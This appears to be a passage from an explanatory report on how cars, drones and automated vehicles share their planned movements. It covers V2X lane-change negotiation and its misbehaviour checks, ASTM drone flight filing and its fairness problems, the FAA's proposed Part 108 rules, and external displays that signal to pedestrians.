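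The researchers compared two versions of the same lane-change procedure, which differed only in how a car predicted the traffic around it before making a request. In the baseline, the car assumed that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speeds, while in the other version it had access to their planned paths. The researchers ran both versions at two traffic densities, first on a clear road and then with a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane halfway along.

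| Road and vehicles per km per lane | Success rate, constant speed | Success rate, planned paths | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 15 | 57.3% | 85.2% | 4.1 → 4.4 | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| Clear, 25 | 41.0% | 79.1% | 5.1 → 6.2 | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| Blocked lane, 15 | 55.3% | 84.6% | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Blocked lane, 25 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 4.5 → 6.0 | 5.0 → 1.6 |

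The success rates rose mainly because cars made fewer hopeless requests. On the clear road at the lower density, the number of successful lane changes rose by only 7 per cent, while the number of failures fell by 77 per cent. At the higher density, successes rose by 22 per cent and failures fell by 69 per cent. Successful lane changes also happened closer to the time the car had intended.

These figures are close to a best case. In the planned-path version, the software calculated where each vehicle would go by running the simulator's own models of how vehicles accelerate, brake and change lanes, rather than by using the contents of received messages. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues call this an "upper-bound prediction" in their 2026 paper on cancellation. It amounts to assuming that every vehicle has the equipment, reports its plans accurately and can predict its own path almost exactly.

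The baseline was also weak. The researchers got similar results when they assumed constant acceleration, but they did not test the more sophisticated prediction methods that a real automated car might use. The baseline covered only the nearest vehicles, while the planned-path version covered everything up to 500 metres ahead. Some of the improvement may come from looking further down the road, which a car could also do with ordinary status messages and a good model of traffic.

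Even with near-perfect plans, 15 to 21 per cent of attempts failed, mostly because of events more than 500 metres ahead. Real traffic will also contain many cars that cannot take part. If one car in ten has the equipment, only about one pair in a hundred can negotiate, rising to a quarter of pairs if half the cars have it.

### A more cautious receiver

Wang and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and Toyota, compared status-sharing with intent-sharing in a merge where the waiting car prepares for the worst. After accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for 5 seconds, the approaching car could be 37.5 metres beyond where a steady speed would take it. If it keeps to the speed limit it has declared, it can be at most 2.2 metres beyond that point. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues cite later experiments by the same group as further evidence that sharing plans reduces uncertainty about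 where a car will go.

The two comparisons measure different benefits. A cautious car without the other car's plan stays safe but passes up gaps it could have used. A car that assumes constant speed requests help too readily, and its requests often fail. Real cars would probably behave somewhere in between, so neither result shows how large the benefit would be on a real road.

The Michigan example also shows why false plans are dangerous. A waiting car that relies on the declared limit no longer allows for the other 35 metres. If the approaching car accelerates anyway, the waiting car may already have pulled out.

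### The cost in radio capacity

Cars send these messages over a shared short-range radio channel. In one set of simulations, a message with a planned path took up 329 bytes, and adding a desired path raised that to 608. With 25 vehicles per kilometre in each of six lanes, about 150 vehicles are within 500 metres of any point on the road. If each sent its planned path ten times a second, together they would send about 3.9 megabits a second. The simulated radio could carry 6 megabits a second, so planned paths alone would fill about two thirds of the channel. One European method of congestion control is designed to keep the channel busy 68 per cent of the time, so there would be almost no room left for status messages.

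If each vehicle sent its path once a second, the load would fall below 7 per cent. The rule that tracks changes produces a load close to this when traffic is steady, but cars send their paths more often when their plans keep changing, which is also when other cars most need the information.

Congestion control can disrupt a manoeuvre. Some methods work at the radio level and may discard a message a car has already produced, such as an acceptance. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues recommend methods that limit how many messages each application creates, because these change the timing of messages without dropping any.

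### How the messages could be false

Some cars would broadcast false paths by mistake. ETSI warns that a car with a poor estimate of its own position could appear to be planning a manoeuvre in the wrong lane. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, an error of 2 metres is enough to cause this.

Under ETSI's rules, cars slow down if a conflict persists, regardless of who has the right of way. An impatient driver could therefore announce a false path into the next lane to make others brake and clear some road. This resembles Aumann's problem in the stag hunt, because the sender benefits if others believe the announcement, whatever the sender plans to do.

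A car could also accept a request and then not slow down. In the lane change above, A moves over only once the gap is large enough, and ETSI expects A's on-board sensors to confirm this. The broken agreement therefore makes A wait a few seconds. If A relied on the acceptance alone, it could cause a collision.

One transmitter could pose as several cars, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. Ten invented cars could look like a traffic jam or back up each other's false reports. Privacy protection makes this easier. Cars hold several certificates and switch between them, because anyone with enough receivers could follow a car across a city if it always used the same identity. Someone who got a car's private keys could use several of its identities at once.

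Changing identities can also disrupt cooperation between honest cars. If B changes its identity halfway through a lane change, A can no longer tell whether the car making room is the one that agreed to. ETSI suggests letting cars keep the same identity for a limited time while they finish the maneuver.

### Checking the sender and the message

A receiver first checks a message's signature and certificate, which lets it reject messages from an attacker who has a radio but no valid key. Certificates can also limit what their holders may send, so an ordinary car could not issue orders reserved for the police. These checks do not stop the owner of an approved car who has tampered with its software.

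The receiver then checks whether the message is physically plausible. A car that announces it will go from 30 metres per second to a standstill in one second would have to brake at about three times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres on a dry road allow about a third of that. The receiver can also compare successive messages to detect impossible movements, such as a jump of 200 metres in a tenth of a second.

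ETSI (2023) has published tests for software that looks for faults of this kind. The tests cover security faults and implausible speeds, positions and accelerations, but only in status messages, not in planned paths. Even if software checked whether planned paths were plausible, it wouldn't catch a careful liar, who would announce a path that a real car could drive.

Next, the receiver compares the message with its own sensor readings and other vehicles' reports. If a message places a car 40 metres ahead in the next lane, but the radar has a clear view of an empty road there, the message is probably false. Two senders that claim the same patch of road cannot both be right. These checks work well against invented cars because they reflect no radar.

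A message about a car's planned path is especially useful when that car is behind a lorry or around a bend, because the receiver cannot see it. For the same reason, the receiver cannot check the message. Other cars may have a better view, but the receiver then has to trust their reports.

### Comparing the declared path with the driven path

A real car can pass all these checks and still broadcast a path it does not plan to drive. The receiver can discover this only by watching whether the car follows that path.

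Suppose a car approaching a side road at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour) declares that it will hold this speed to within 0.5 metres per second. A car waiting at the side road measures the approaching car's position once a second, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.5 metres, and compares it with the position expected from the declared speed. The waiting car allows a difference of 1.5 metres for measurement error (three standard deviations), plus 0.5 metres for each second since the declaration to cover the speed tolerance. It raises an alert if the difference is larger.

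| Time | Declared position | Measured position | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14 m | 14.3 m | 0.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 s | 28 m | 24.8 m | 3.2 m | 2.5 m |
| 3 s | 42 m | 30.4 m | 11.6 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 s | 56 m | 30.2 m | 25.8 m | 3.5 m |

A child runs into the road and the car brakes hard. The alert comes at 2 seconds, and by 4 seconds the car is more than 25 metres short of its declared position. The measurements would be exactly the same if the car had planned to stop all along.

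Sensor error can also cause false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one measurement in 370 will be off by more than three standard deviations. With that threshold and ten independent checks a second, a car that kept exactly to its plan would trigger an alert about every 37 seconds. A monitor should therefore wait for several departures in a row before raising an alert, although this gives the receiver less time to react.

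An honest car can avoid the accusation by promptly broadcasting its new plan. If the child appears after 1 second, the car's new path ends in a stop and differs from the old one by far more than 1.5 metres. Under the rule that tracks changes, the car sends the new path about a tenth of a second later. The waiting car then compares its measurements with the new path and finds nothing wrong.

A dishonest car can also misuse corrections by announcing a false path, waiting for another car to give way and then sending a correction. If receivers compare its driving only with its latest announced path, they will see no mismatch. To detect the deception, they would also need to keep the earlier paths and record how often the car withdraws one just after someone else has acted on it.

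Even then, it would take many encounters to tell a liar from an unlucky honest car. In the simulation with near-perfect plans, about a fifth of agreed lane changes failed in the heavier traffic. If each honest attempt had a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, about one honest car in 30 would fail at least five of its first ten attempts. An authority that excluded every car with that record would exclude many honest ones. Cars that often drive in heavy traffic would be most at risk, because their plans fail more often.

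### Reporting and revocation

A receiver that detects a false message can report the sender and ignore it for the rest of the encounter. ETSI wants cars to report misbehaviour both to the security system and to the other vehicles in the manoeuvre. In the European design, reports go to a central misbehaviour authority, which decides whether to act.

The signed messages are good evidence of what the sender declared, but the measurements of what it then did come from the reporting car, which may have a faulty sensor or send false reports. An authority therefore needs reports from several independent cars and must check that they do not all come from one sender using several identities.

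The authority also needs to link the different identities a car has used. Other cars should not be able to do this, because the identities change to prevent tracking. A driver who meets the same dishonest car every morning may therefore be unable to recognise it from its messages, and only the authority can build up a record of its behaviour.

If the evidence is strong enough, the authority can revoke the car's certificates by putting them on a list that other cars check, or refuse to issue new ones when they expire. Both take much longer than the 8 seconds a coordinated lane change can last, so they can protect cars that encounter the sender later but not the car that received the false message.

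The threat of revocation may also deter some owners from cheating. But a car without certificates can still drive, so unless the law adds a fine, its owner loses only the benefits of coordination, which are small while few other cars can coordinate.

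## Drones that file their flights before take-off

A car's planned path covers only the next few seconds, but a drone operator can file a whole flight before take-off. Other operators then have to plan around it. Operators mainly file flights for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight, for example to deliver parcels or inspect railway lines. These drones fly low, where no air traffic controller keeps them apart.

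ASTM International, a standards body, published the rules for filing in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually known as F3548-21. Each operator works through a service supplier, whose software files flights and compares them with other operators' flights. ASTM estimates that filing makes collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The benefit depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray from their plans.

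### A flight as a chain of volumes

ASTM calls a filed flight an operational intent. It consists of one or more four-dimensional volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start time and an end time. The start is the earliest moment the drone might enter the block, and the end is the latest moment it might leave.

Suppose drone A will fly 3 kilometres in a straight line at 15 metres per second, starting at 10:00. Its supplier could divide the route into four blocks, each 40 metres wide, and add 10 seconds at each end in case of wind or a late departure.

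| Stretch of route | When the drone should be there | Time filed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–750 m | 10:00:00–10:00:50 | 09:59:50–10:01:00 |
| 750–1,500 m | 10:00:50–10:01:40 | 10:00:40–10:01:50 |
| 1,500–2,250 m | 10:01:40–10:02:30 | 10:01:30–10:02:40 |
| 2,250–3,000 m | 10:02:30–10:03:20 | 10:02:20–10:03:30 |

A single block would have closed the whole route to others for 220 seconds. The chain closes each quarter of the route for 70 seconds, so it uses less than a third as much airspace multiplied by time. Some flights cannot use a chain. For example, a photographer circling a building without a fixed path would file one block for the whole flight.

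Two filings conflict if any block in one overlaps any block in the other in both space and time. Computers can check this quickly without data about the drones, because the supplier that files each flight has already allowed for how accurately the drone flies. An operator with a precise drone can therefore file narrower blocks. If operators shared only their routes, every supplier would need to know the performance of every drone.

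### The shared directory and the key

No central computer holds all the flight plans. Suppliers in a region share a directory, which records roughly where each filed flight will be and which supplier has the details. To file drone A's flight, its supplier goes through five steps:

1. It asks the directory which filings are near A's route.
2. It asks the suppliers of those flights for the exact volumes. Each filing comes with a version number, a string of characters that changes whenever the filing does.
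3. It compares A's volumes with the others and changes A's route or departure time if they conflict.
4. It sends A's filing to the directory with a key, which is a list of the version numbers of all the relevant filings.
5. The directory compares the key with its own records. If a number is missing or out of date, it rejects the filing and the supplier has to start again.

The key prevents two operators from claiming the same airspace at the same moment. Suppose the suppliers for drones A and B both see at 9:30 that a crossing is empty and decide to use it at 10:01. A's filing reaches the directory first. B's filing arrives a second later, but the directory rejects it because its key lacks the version number of A's new filing. B's supplier then has to fetch A's volumes and finds the conflict before either drone has taken off.

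The key shows that a supplier had the current version of every relevant filing, but not that the supplier compared them correctly. The directory can't check the comparison because it stores only a rough location for each flight. A supplier with faulty software could therefore send a correct key with a filing that overlaps another. Impostors are less of a worry because a supplier needs a signed access token to use the directory, and each token expires within an hour.

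The standard covers how suppliers detect conflicts but lets each supplier choose how to resolve them. If a supplier can't find a free route, the flight is not accepted.

### One drone that drifts off its route

Every filing is in one of several states, and the rules for sharing it depend on the state.

| State | Meaning | Key needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The flight has a place in the airspace but has not started | Yes |
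| Activated | The operator is using the filed volumes | Yes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes but may return | No |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | No |

A fifth state, Ended, removes the filing from the system.

At 10:01:10 a gust pushes drone A 25 metres to the right of its route, which puts it 5 metres outside its volume. Its supplier sees this in the drone's position reports, changes the state to Nonconforming and adds a new volume covering the area where the drone may be until it gets back. This volume overlaps the flight of drone B, which is inspecting a power line nearby. B's supplier gets a notification and can ask for A's current position. B's operator then decides whether to hover, land or carry on.

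If A gets back inside its original volume, its supplier removes the extra one and returns the flight to Activated. If a motor has failed and A can't get back, the flight becomes Contingent. This also happens automatically if A stays Nonconforming for too long. The supplier then replaces all the original volumes with new ones that cover wherever the drone might go. If the operator has lost control completely, that could be everywhere within range of the remaining battery. A Contingent flight can never return to Activated.

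The last two states need no key because they describe what is happening, not what the operator wants to happen. A drone that has been blown off course may already be in someone else's airspace. If the directory accepted only filings without conflicts, it would reject the warning when other operators needed it. A supplier does need a current key to return the flight to Activated, because the flight is then claiming airspace again.

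This arrangement puts the burden on operators who have kept to their plans. B's operator has to deal with A's drift, and anyone filing a new flight must plan around A's extra volume. A dishonest operator could exploit this by deliberately leaving its volume to take a shortcut through airspace it could not have filed for. One such flight would look like bad luck, so the standard also has suppliers or operators track conformance over many flights. An operator whose drones are often outside their volumes gets a warning, though the cause may be innocent, such as volumes that are too small for the drone.

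Both kinds of monitoring usually rely on position reports from the drone. Cars can check each other's messages with radar, but a supplier has only what the drone or its operator sends. If a drone's navigation is wrong by 30 metres, it may report that it is inside its volume when it is not. Missing reports count against the drone, so an operator cannot hide that it has left its volume by turning the reports off. Regulators can approve other methods, such as having a person watch the drone when it flies under a bridge and loses its radio link.

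The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes trials of the standard with six suppliers, which ended in April 2023. The FAA concluded that the standard should support both filing and live monitoring across several suppliers. It listed tracking conformance over many flights among the parts that still needed work.

### Outside the volume for one minute in twenty

The standard requires operators to make their volumes large enough to contain the drone for at least 95 per cent of its flight time. A drone on a 20-minute flight can therefore spend a minute outside and still comply.

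This rule is not enough to work out the risk of a collision, according to Xue, Kuo and colleagues in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*. A drone that strays by 2 metres and one that strays by 200 both count as outside. The NASA-led team proposed also requiring operators to show how their drones' positions are distributed, for example that they follow a normal distribution.

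They also proposed a gap between volumes. The current standard allows two volumes to be side by side as long as they do not touch. Suppose two drones fly next to each other along the middle of neighbouring volumes, each 40 metres wide. If each drone's sideways errors are normally distributed and the drone stays within its volume 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the two are within 3 metres of each other sideways at any moment is about 1 in 270. With a 20-metre gap between the volumes, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000.

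The 95 per cent rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so an operator can improve its conformance by filing larger volumes. If the drone in this example had a volume 80 metres wide, it would be outside the volume less than 0.01 per cent of the time, but it would take up twice as much airspace. ASTM intends volumes to be as small as safety allows, but an operator with a near-perfect record may be filing larger volumes than it needs.

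### What happened in simulated cities

In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov and colleagues from Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used simulations to test how much filing reduces collisions. In the simpler simulation, drones flew out and back between random points in a square 25 kilometres across. The other covered a 5-kilometre square of Denver, where half the flights delivered parcels from warehouses and the rest included inspections along roads and railways. Whenever a new flight conflicted with an earlier one, the software delayed the new flight's departure.

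The researchers added random errors to the simulated drones' speed, heading and altitude, so the drones did not follow their routes exactly. They chose combinations of errors and volume sizes that kept the drones inside their volumes 95 or 99 per cent of the time. They defined a collision as two drones coming within 3 metres of each other horizontally. Collisions were too rare to count reliably, so the researchers estimated them from the number of times drones came within 42.5 metres.

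Filing reduced collisions by about 99 per cent in both settings, however busy the sky was. Raising conformance from 95 to 99 per cent made little difference in the simpler setting, and the researchers did not test the higher rate in Denver.

The share of operators taking part mattered much more. When only 75 per cent of flights took part, a quarter of the safety benefit disappeared in the simpler setting and 41 per cent in Denver. If filing protects two drones only when both file, 44 per cent of the benefit should disappear, because both drones file in only 56 per cent of pairs. The Denver figure is close to this. Evans and colleagues do not explain why the loss was smaller in the simpler setting, but suggest that the complexity of the traffic may affect it.

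If filing prevents 99 per cent of collisions when everyone takes part, 1 per cent remain. With the Denver loss, about 42 per cent remain. Collisions can therefore be about 40 times as common when a quarter of flights stay out as when all take part.

The simulations left out bad weather and restricted airspace. They also left out failures in which a drone abandons its plan altogether.

### How often a drone can leave its plan

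*Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a NASA analysis by Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), examines those failures. It derives, in four steps, a formula for how rarely drones would have to leave their plans for filing alone to be safe enough, without live monitoring.

Suppose a flight has a 1/x chance of leaving its plan at some point, and the plan has n volumes. If the drone is equally likely to leave in any of them, the chance that it leaves in a particular one is 1/(xn). Once it has left, the remaining volumes no longer show where it will be. The i-th volume is therefore wrong if the drone left in that volume or an earlier one, which has a chance of i/(xn). Averaged over all n volumes, the chance that a volume is wrong is (n + 1)/(2xn), or about 1/(2x) if there are many volumes.

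When two drones come close to each other, filing protects them only if both filed volumes are correct at that point. The chance of this is (1 − 1/(2x))².

With m flights per flight hour, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of flights. Multiplying the chances for all the pairs gives (1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1)) as the chance that filing works for everyone.

**The limit.** Let P be the risk of a collision without filing, and T the highest risk that a regulator will accept. Xue and colleagues assume that there is no risk when filing works and that the risk is P when it fails. The overall risk is then P × (1 − (1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1))). Setting this to at most T and rearranging gives:

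1/x ≤ 2(1 − (1 − T/P)^(1/(m(m − 1))))

The slides set T at one collision in 10 million flight hours and use P = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, as their main case. They also try a higher P for denser traffic and a lower one for sparser traffic. The formula gives these limits on how many flights can leave their plans:

| Risk without filing (P) | 2 flights per flight hour | 10 flights per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
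| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 430 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4.5 million |

Filing alone can be enough in sparse traffic, even with unreliable drones. But hardly any drone could meet the limit in dense traffic, so operators would also need live monitoring there.

The formula is probably too strict for busy skies. It treats pairs of flights as independent, but a drone that leaves its plan affects every pair it belongs to. With ten flights, the formula counts the same drone's failure nine times. If it counted each flight once, the exponent would be 1/m instead of 1/(m(m − 1)), and the limit in the middle row would be about 1 in 5,000 instead of about 1 in 45,000.

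In other respects the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that every operator files and that drones inside their volumes never collide, although two drones in neighbouring volumes can both drift towards the boundary. It also doesn't show that live monitoring would solve the problem, because Xue and colleagues assume that monitoring immediately detects a drone leaving its volume and that nearby drones then always avoid a collision. In practice, someone has to notice the alert, decide what to do and act in time.

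Whether filing alone is enough also depends on the target. When Xue and colleagues calculated the limit using injuries to people on the ground, with a target of 15 per million flight hours, they found filing alone was enough over rural, suburban and urban areas. They note that this target would allow 766 injuries a year if 10,000 drones flew for 14 hours a day.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The Airbus and Johns Hopkins team and the NASA team reached different conclusions about conformance because they measured different failures. In the Airbus and Johns Hopkins simulations, conformance hardly mattered, since drones wobbled around their routes but kept heading for the right place. The NASA team assumed that a drone that left its plan would not come back, and found that leaving the plan was decisive.

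The second kind of failure barely changes a conformance rate. If one flight in 1,000 left its plan halfway through and never returned, the fleet would spend just 0.05 per cent of its total flight time outside its volumes for this reason. The difference between 95 and 99 per cent conformance is 80 times as large. A fleet could therefore easily pass the 95 per cent test and still have far too many runaway drones for a busy city.

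The two results are also numerically consistent. If the risk without filing is one collision in 10,000 flight hours, a 99 per cent reduction brings it down to one in a million, which is still ten times NASA's target.

This means a regulator would do better to know how many flights become Contingent, and how many nearby drones have filed nothing, than to rely on the average time spent inside the volumes.

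### Filing early and filing too much

So far, every operator has tried to file an honest plan. But filing a flight also reserves airspace, so an operator may gain from filing a flight it doesn't need.

Regulators can give some flights, such as ambulance flights, a higher priority. If two flights have equal priority and the regulator does not allow them to overlap, ASTM's standard gives the airspace to the one filed first, and the other has to go around or wait.

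Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated how this rule affects competitors in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*. Two delivery companies served the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. One always filed when it was ready to take off, while the other filed up to 30 minutes ahead. When two flights conflicted, the one filed later had its departure delayed.

When each company flew 25 flights an hour, filing early hardly mattered, because average delays never exceeded 9 seconds. At 250 flights an hour, the company that filed 30 minutes ahead waited just over 30 minutes on average, and the other company waited more than an hour and 45 minutes. In a similar test with air taxis, the early filer waited about a minute and the other company more than 20.

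These delays are probably longer than real ones would be, because the simulated companies could not choose another route and each sent all its parcels from one warehouse. But the direction of the effect is clear. Some businesses can't file early, even if they would gain from it. A company that inspects roofs may know its flights a week ahead, but one that delivers hot food learns of each flight only when a customer orders.

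Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2022), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, argue that the rule wastes airspace even if everyone is honest. A surveyor who could fly at any time of day might file for noon a week in advance and block an urgent delivery, although they would gladly move if asked.

The problem gets worse if operators are not honest. When reservations are free and easy to cancel, an operator's best strategy in a crowded area is to reserve as much as possible, as early as possible, and decide later what to use. Seuken and colleagues also warn of operators who take unnecessary detours to keep a competitor out. Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management*, add that operators may file fake flights or exaggerate their drones' limitations.

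In stag hunt terms, such a filing is self-committing but not self-signalling. An operator whose flight has been accepted has a clear path and good reason to fly it. But an operator with no intention of flying would also benefit from filing, because it would keep the option to fly and keep rivals out of the airspace.

Conformance monitoring cannot catch phantom flights, because no drone takes off. The operator cancels the filing, the supplier removes it from the system, and the operator's conformance record still shows no violations.

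Airlines have behaved similarly. Evans, Egorov and Munn report that the FAA once allocated landing slots at congested US airports by each flight's estimated time of arrival. An airline that reported a delay or cancellation risked losing its slot, so airlines stopped reporting them. The FAA and the industry then changed the rules so that an airline could keep the slot and use it for another of its flights, which gave airlines a reason to report their true plans.

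### Why operators may not want to file

Drone delivery companies compete with each other and are reluctant to share their plans, as Leet and Morris point out in *Combinatorial Auction-Based Strategic Deconfliction of Federated UTM Airspace*. A competitor who could see every filing from a warehouse could count its deliveries and learn which neighbourhoods it serves.

The standard limits what suppliers reveal. The directory holds only approximate locations, suppliers share exact volumes only with others that need them, and they share a drone's live position only when it has left its plan. But a supplier can subscribe to an area and receive the details of every new flight there, even if it has no flights there itself. Chin and colleagues note that the same company could be both a supplier and an operator. Such a company could use its subscription to watch its rivals.

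Secrecy therefore conflicts directly with safety here. The Denver simulation suggests that the benefit of filing would fall by 41 per cent if a quarter of flights were not filed, and the operators who did file would bear much of that loss. Voluntary filing seems unlikely to be enough in a busy city.

### Remedies for unfair filing

The 2021 standard has no rules on fairness, but it requires suppliers to log information that could help ASTM write them later. European regulators have also proposed monitoring for operators who exploit the system and adjusting the rules in response.

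Seuken and colleagues call this approach flawed, because the records may look fine even when everyone is manipulating them. They compare it with cities that assign children to schools by asking parents to rank them. Parents learn to put first a school that is likely to accept their child, even if they prefer another. The records then show that nearly every child got their first choice. Similarly, a log of drone flights omits those that operators never filed because the airspace already looked full. It could reveal an operator that cancels nine filings in ten, but some honest operators also cancel often, for example because of the weather.

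Evans, Egorov and Munn suggest the simpler change of limiting how early a filing can gain priority. With a 10-minute limit, a flight filed a week ahead would have no advantage over one filed 10 minutes before take-off. This would help the food delivery company but would not stop anyone from filing phantom flights 10 minutes ahead. It would also give operators less certainty, which matters to someone who has to book a film crew.

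A central scheduler could instead share out the delays. Chin and colleagues tested this on simulated deliveries by four operators in Toulouse. By some measures of fairness, they could make the schedule much fairer with almost no increase in total delay. But making it fairer by one measure sometimes made it less fair by another. All the measures also start from the flights that operators have requested, so they would treat a phantom flight like a real one. The system in the ASTM standard also has no central scheduler.

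Leet and Morris propose an auction in which operators bid for complete routes, since half a route is worthless. The auction accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value, and each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

In their example, the first operator can use either of two routes, one worth $4 to it and the other $3. A second operator has only one route, worth $2, which crosses the $4 route. The auction gives the first operator its $3 route and the second its $2 route, because together they are worth $5, more than the $4 route alone. The first operator pays nothing, because the second would get the same route without it. The second pays $1, because without it the first would have had the $4 route, worth $1 more.

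Suppose the first operator tries to get the better route by hiding that it could use the other. It wins the route it values at $4 but displaces the second operator, so it pays $2. It gains $2, but would have gained $3 by being honest. Phantom flights also become expensive, because anyone who reserves airspace that others want has to pay what it was worth to them.

The auction creates new problems. Bidders need to see prices to know which routes they can afford, but a bidder who sees too much can bid just to make a rival pay more. Leet and Morris therefore limit the price information each bidder receives. To stop a rich company from buying everything, they suggest capping each bidder's share of the airspace, for example at 5 per cent. Seuken and colleagues warn that operators might also collude or pose as several bidders. Many drone companies are too small to employ someone to manage their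 bids, so the auction would have to be simple or largely automatic.

A limit on how early operators can file is the easiest of these remedies to add to the present system, but even that seems unnecessary at 25 flights an hour. Auctions would make sense only where operators regularly compete for the same airspace.

### The proposed American rules

In the United States, operators have needed a waiver or exemption to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules to replace this system. Part 108 would cover flights up to 400 feet above the ground by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Under Part 146, the FAA would certify the companies that provide automated data services to operators (Goldstein, *AAM Memo*). These services include drone traffic management, so certification would give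 the FAA some control over the companies that file and compare flights.

Filing keeps drones apart from each other but does little to keep them away from crewed aircraft. The ASTM standard covers a crewed flight only if an authorised body has marked its airspace in the system. A crop-spraying aircraft or a helicopter at 300 feet usually won't have filed anything there.

The FAA's answer relies on status-sharing. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that continually broadcasts their position. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the proposal. Drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative. If a crewed aircraft did not broadcast, the drone would have the right of way, with three exceptions:

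- in the controlled airspace around busier airports, known as Class B and Class C;
- when the aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over the most densely populated areas.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received discussed right of way. Many commenters objected that the rules would differ from place to place and confuse pilots, or that crewed aircraft could not in practice give way to drones. A pilot can avoid a drone only after spotting it, and a small drone is hard to see from a moving aircraft. The drone's filed plan would not help, because the pilot has no access to it.

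The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wanted to keep the existing rules, which depend on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wanted every drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. Other commenters replied that such equipment would be too expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety benefit. Some thought the only workable solution was to make all low-flying aircraft broadcast. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost to aircraft owners.

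Each side wants the other to pay for the equipment. One clear advantage of AOPA's approach is that it still works when a transmitter fails or a pilot forgets to switch it on. Under the FAA's proposal, an aircraft with a broken transmitter could lose its right of way without the pilot knowing. The FAA seems aware of this, since it has asked whether the alternative devices can warn users of a fault.

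The FAA included that question in a second round of comments, which it opened for two weeks in January 2026. NBAA, the business aviation association, responded by asking for a group of experts to study the devices. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

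Congress had given the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA missed the deadline, and the review was still under way on 8 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The drone industry's association, AUVSI, called for both parts to be published immediately because operators had planned around the deadline. AOPA had asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal before issuing a final rule.

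### The European rules

Seuken and colleagues report that the European Union's regulation for drone traffic, called U-space, uses the first-come, first-served rule for reserving airspace. European operators will therefore have the same reasons to file early and file too much once the airspace gets crowded.

The adoption of U-space may take some time. In July 2025 Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, described a "logjam" and said the delay was starting to hurt the European drone industry.

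The technical systems on the two continents may still be similar. European guidance names the ASTM standard as a possible way to comply with the U-space rules, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*. The planned revision would add rules on priority, negotiation and fairness, and let flights overlap more freely where regulators allow it.

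## Driverless cars that signal to pedestrians

Pedestrians cannot receive the messages that cars send each other, so an automated car has to show them its plans. Human drivers do this with a nod, a wave or eye contact, but an automated car may have nobody at the wheel. Engineers have tried to replace these gestures with lamps, light bands, words, symbols and images projected onto the road. Researchers call these displays external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs.

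*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes two early concepts, a Mercedes car that projected a pedestrian crossing onto the road in front of it and a car from the engineering firm Semcon that showed a smile on its front grille. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies cars that project their planned path.

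### Status, intention and instruction

A status signal shows what the car is doing now, for example that it is driving itself. An intention signal, such as "I am stopping", announces what the car plans to do. An instruction, such as "cross now", tells the pedestrian what to do.

Designers are widely advised not to have cars give pedestrians instructions such as "cross now", mainly because a car controls only its own movement. A car that has stopped cannot stop a van that is overtaking it, and its sensors may not have detected the van. A pedestrian who sees the instruction may assume that the whole road is clear. If the van then hits the pedestrian, the maker of the first car may share the blame. A private car also has no authority to direct people on foot.

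Holländer and colleagues note that some people read a car's display as an instruction to cross, while others read it as the car's intention. Careful wording does not fully solve this problem, and a green walking figure could easily be read either way.

### What regulators allow in 2026

Regulators have concentrated on signals that show whether a car is driving itself. The usual signal is a steady turquoise lamp. Mercedes-Benz chose turquoise partly because other vehicle lights don't use it. Its lamps shine when the car is using Drive Pilot, a system that drives in certain conditions while the person at the wheel does something else. They also let police see whether a driver looking at a phone is allowed to do so.

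Germany has approved the Mercedes lamps for testing until July 2028, according to *Mercedes-Benz Becomes First Automaker Approved for Special Marker Lights for Automated Driving* (2025). The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) announced an experimental permit to study how other road users react to them. Nevada has also given permission.

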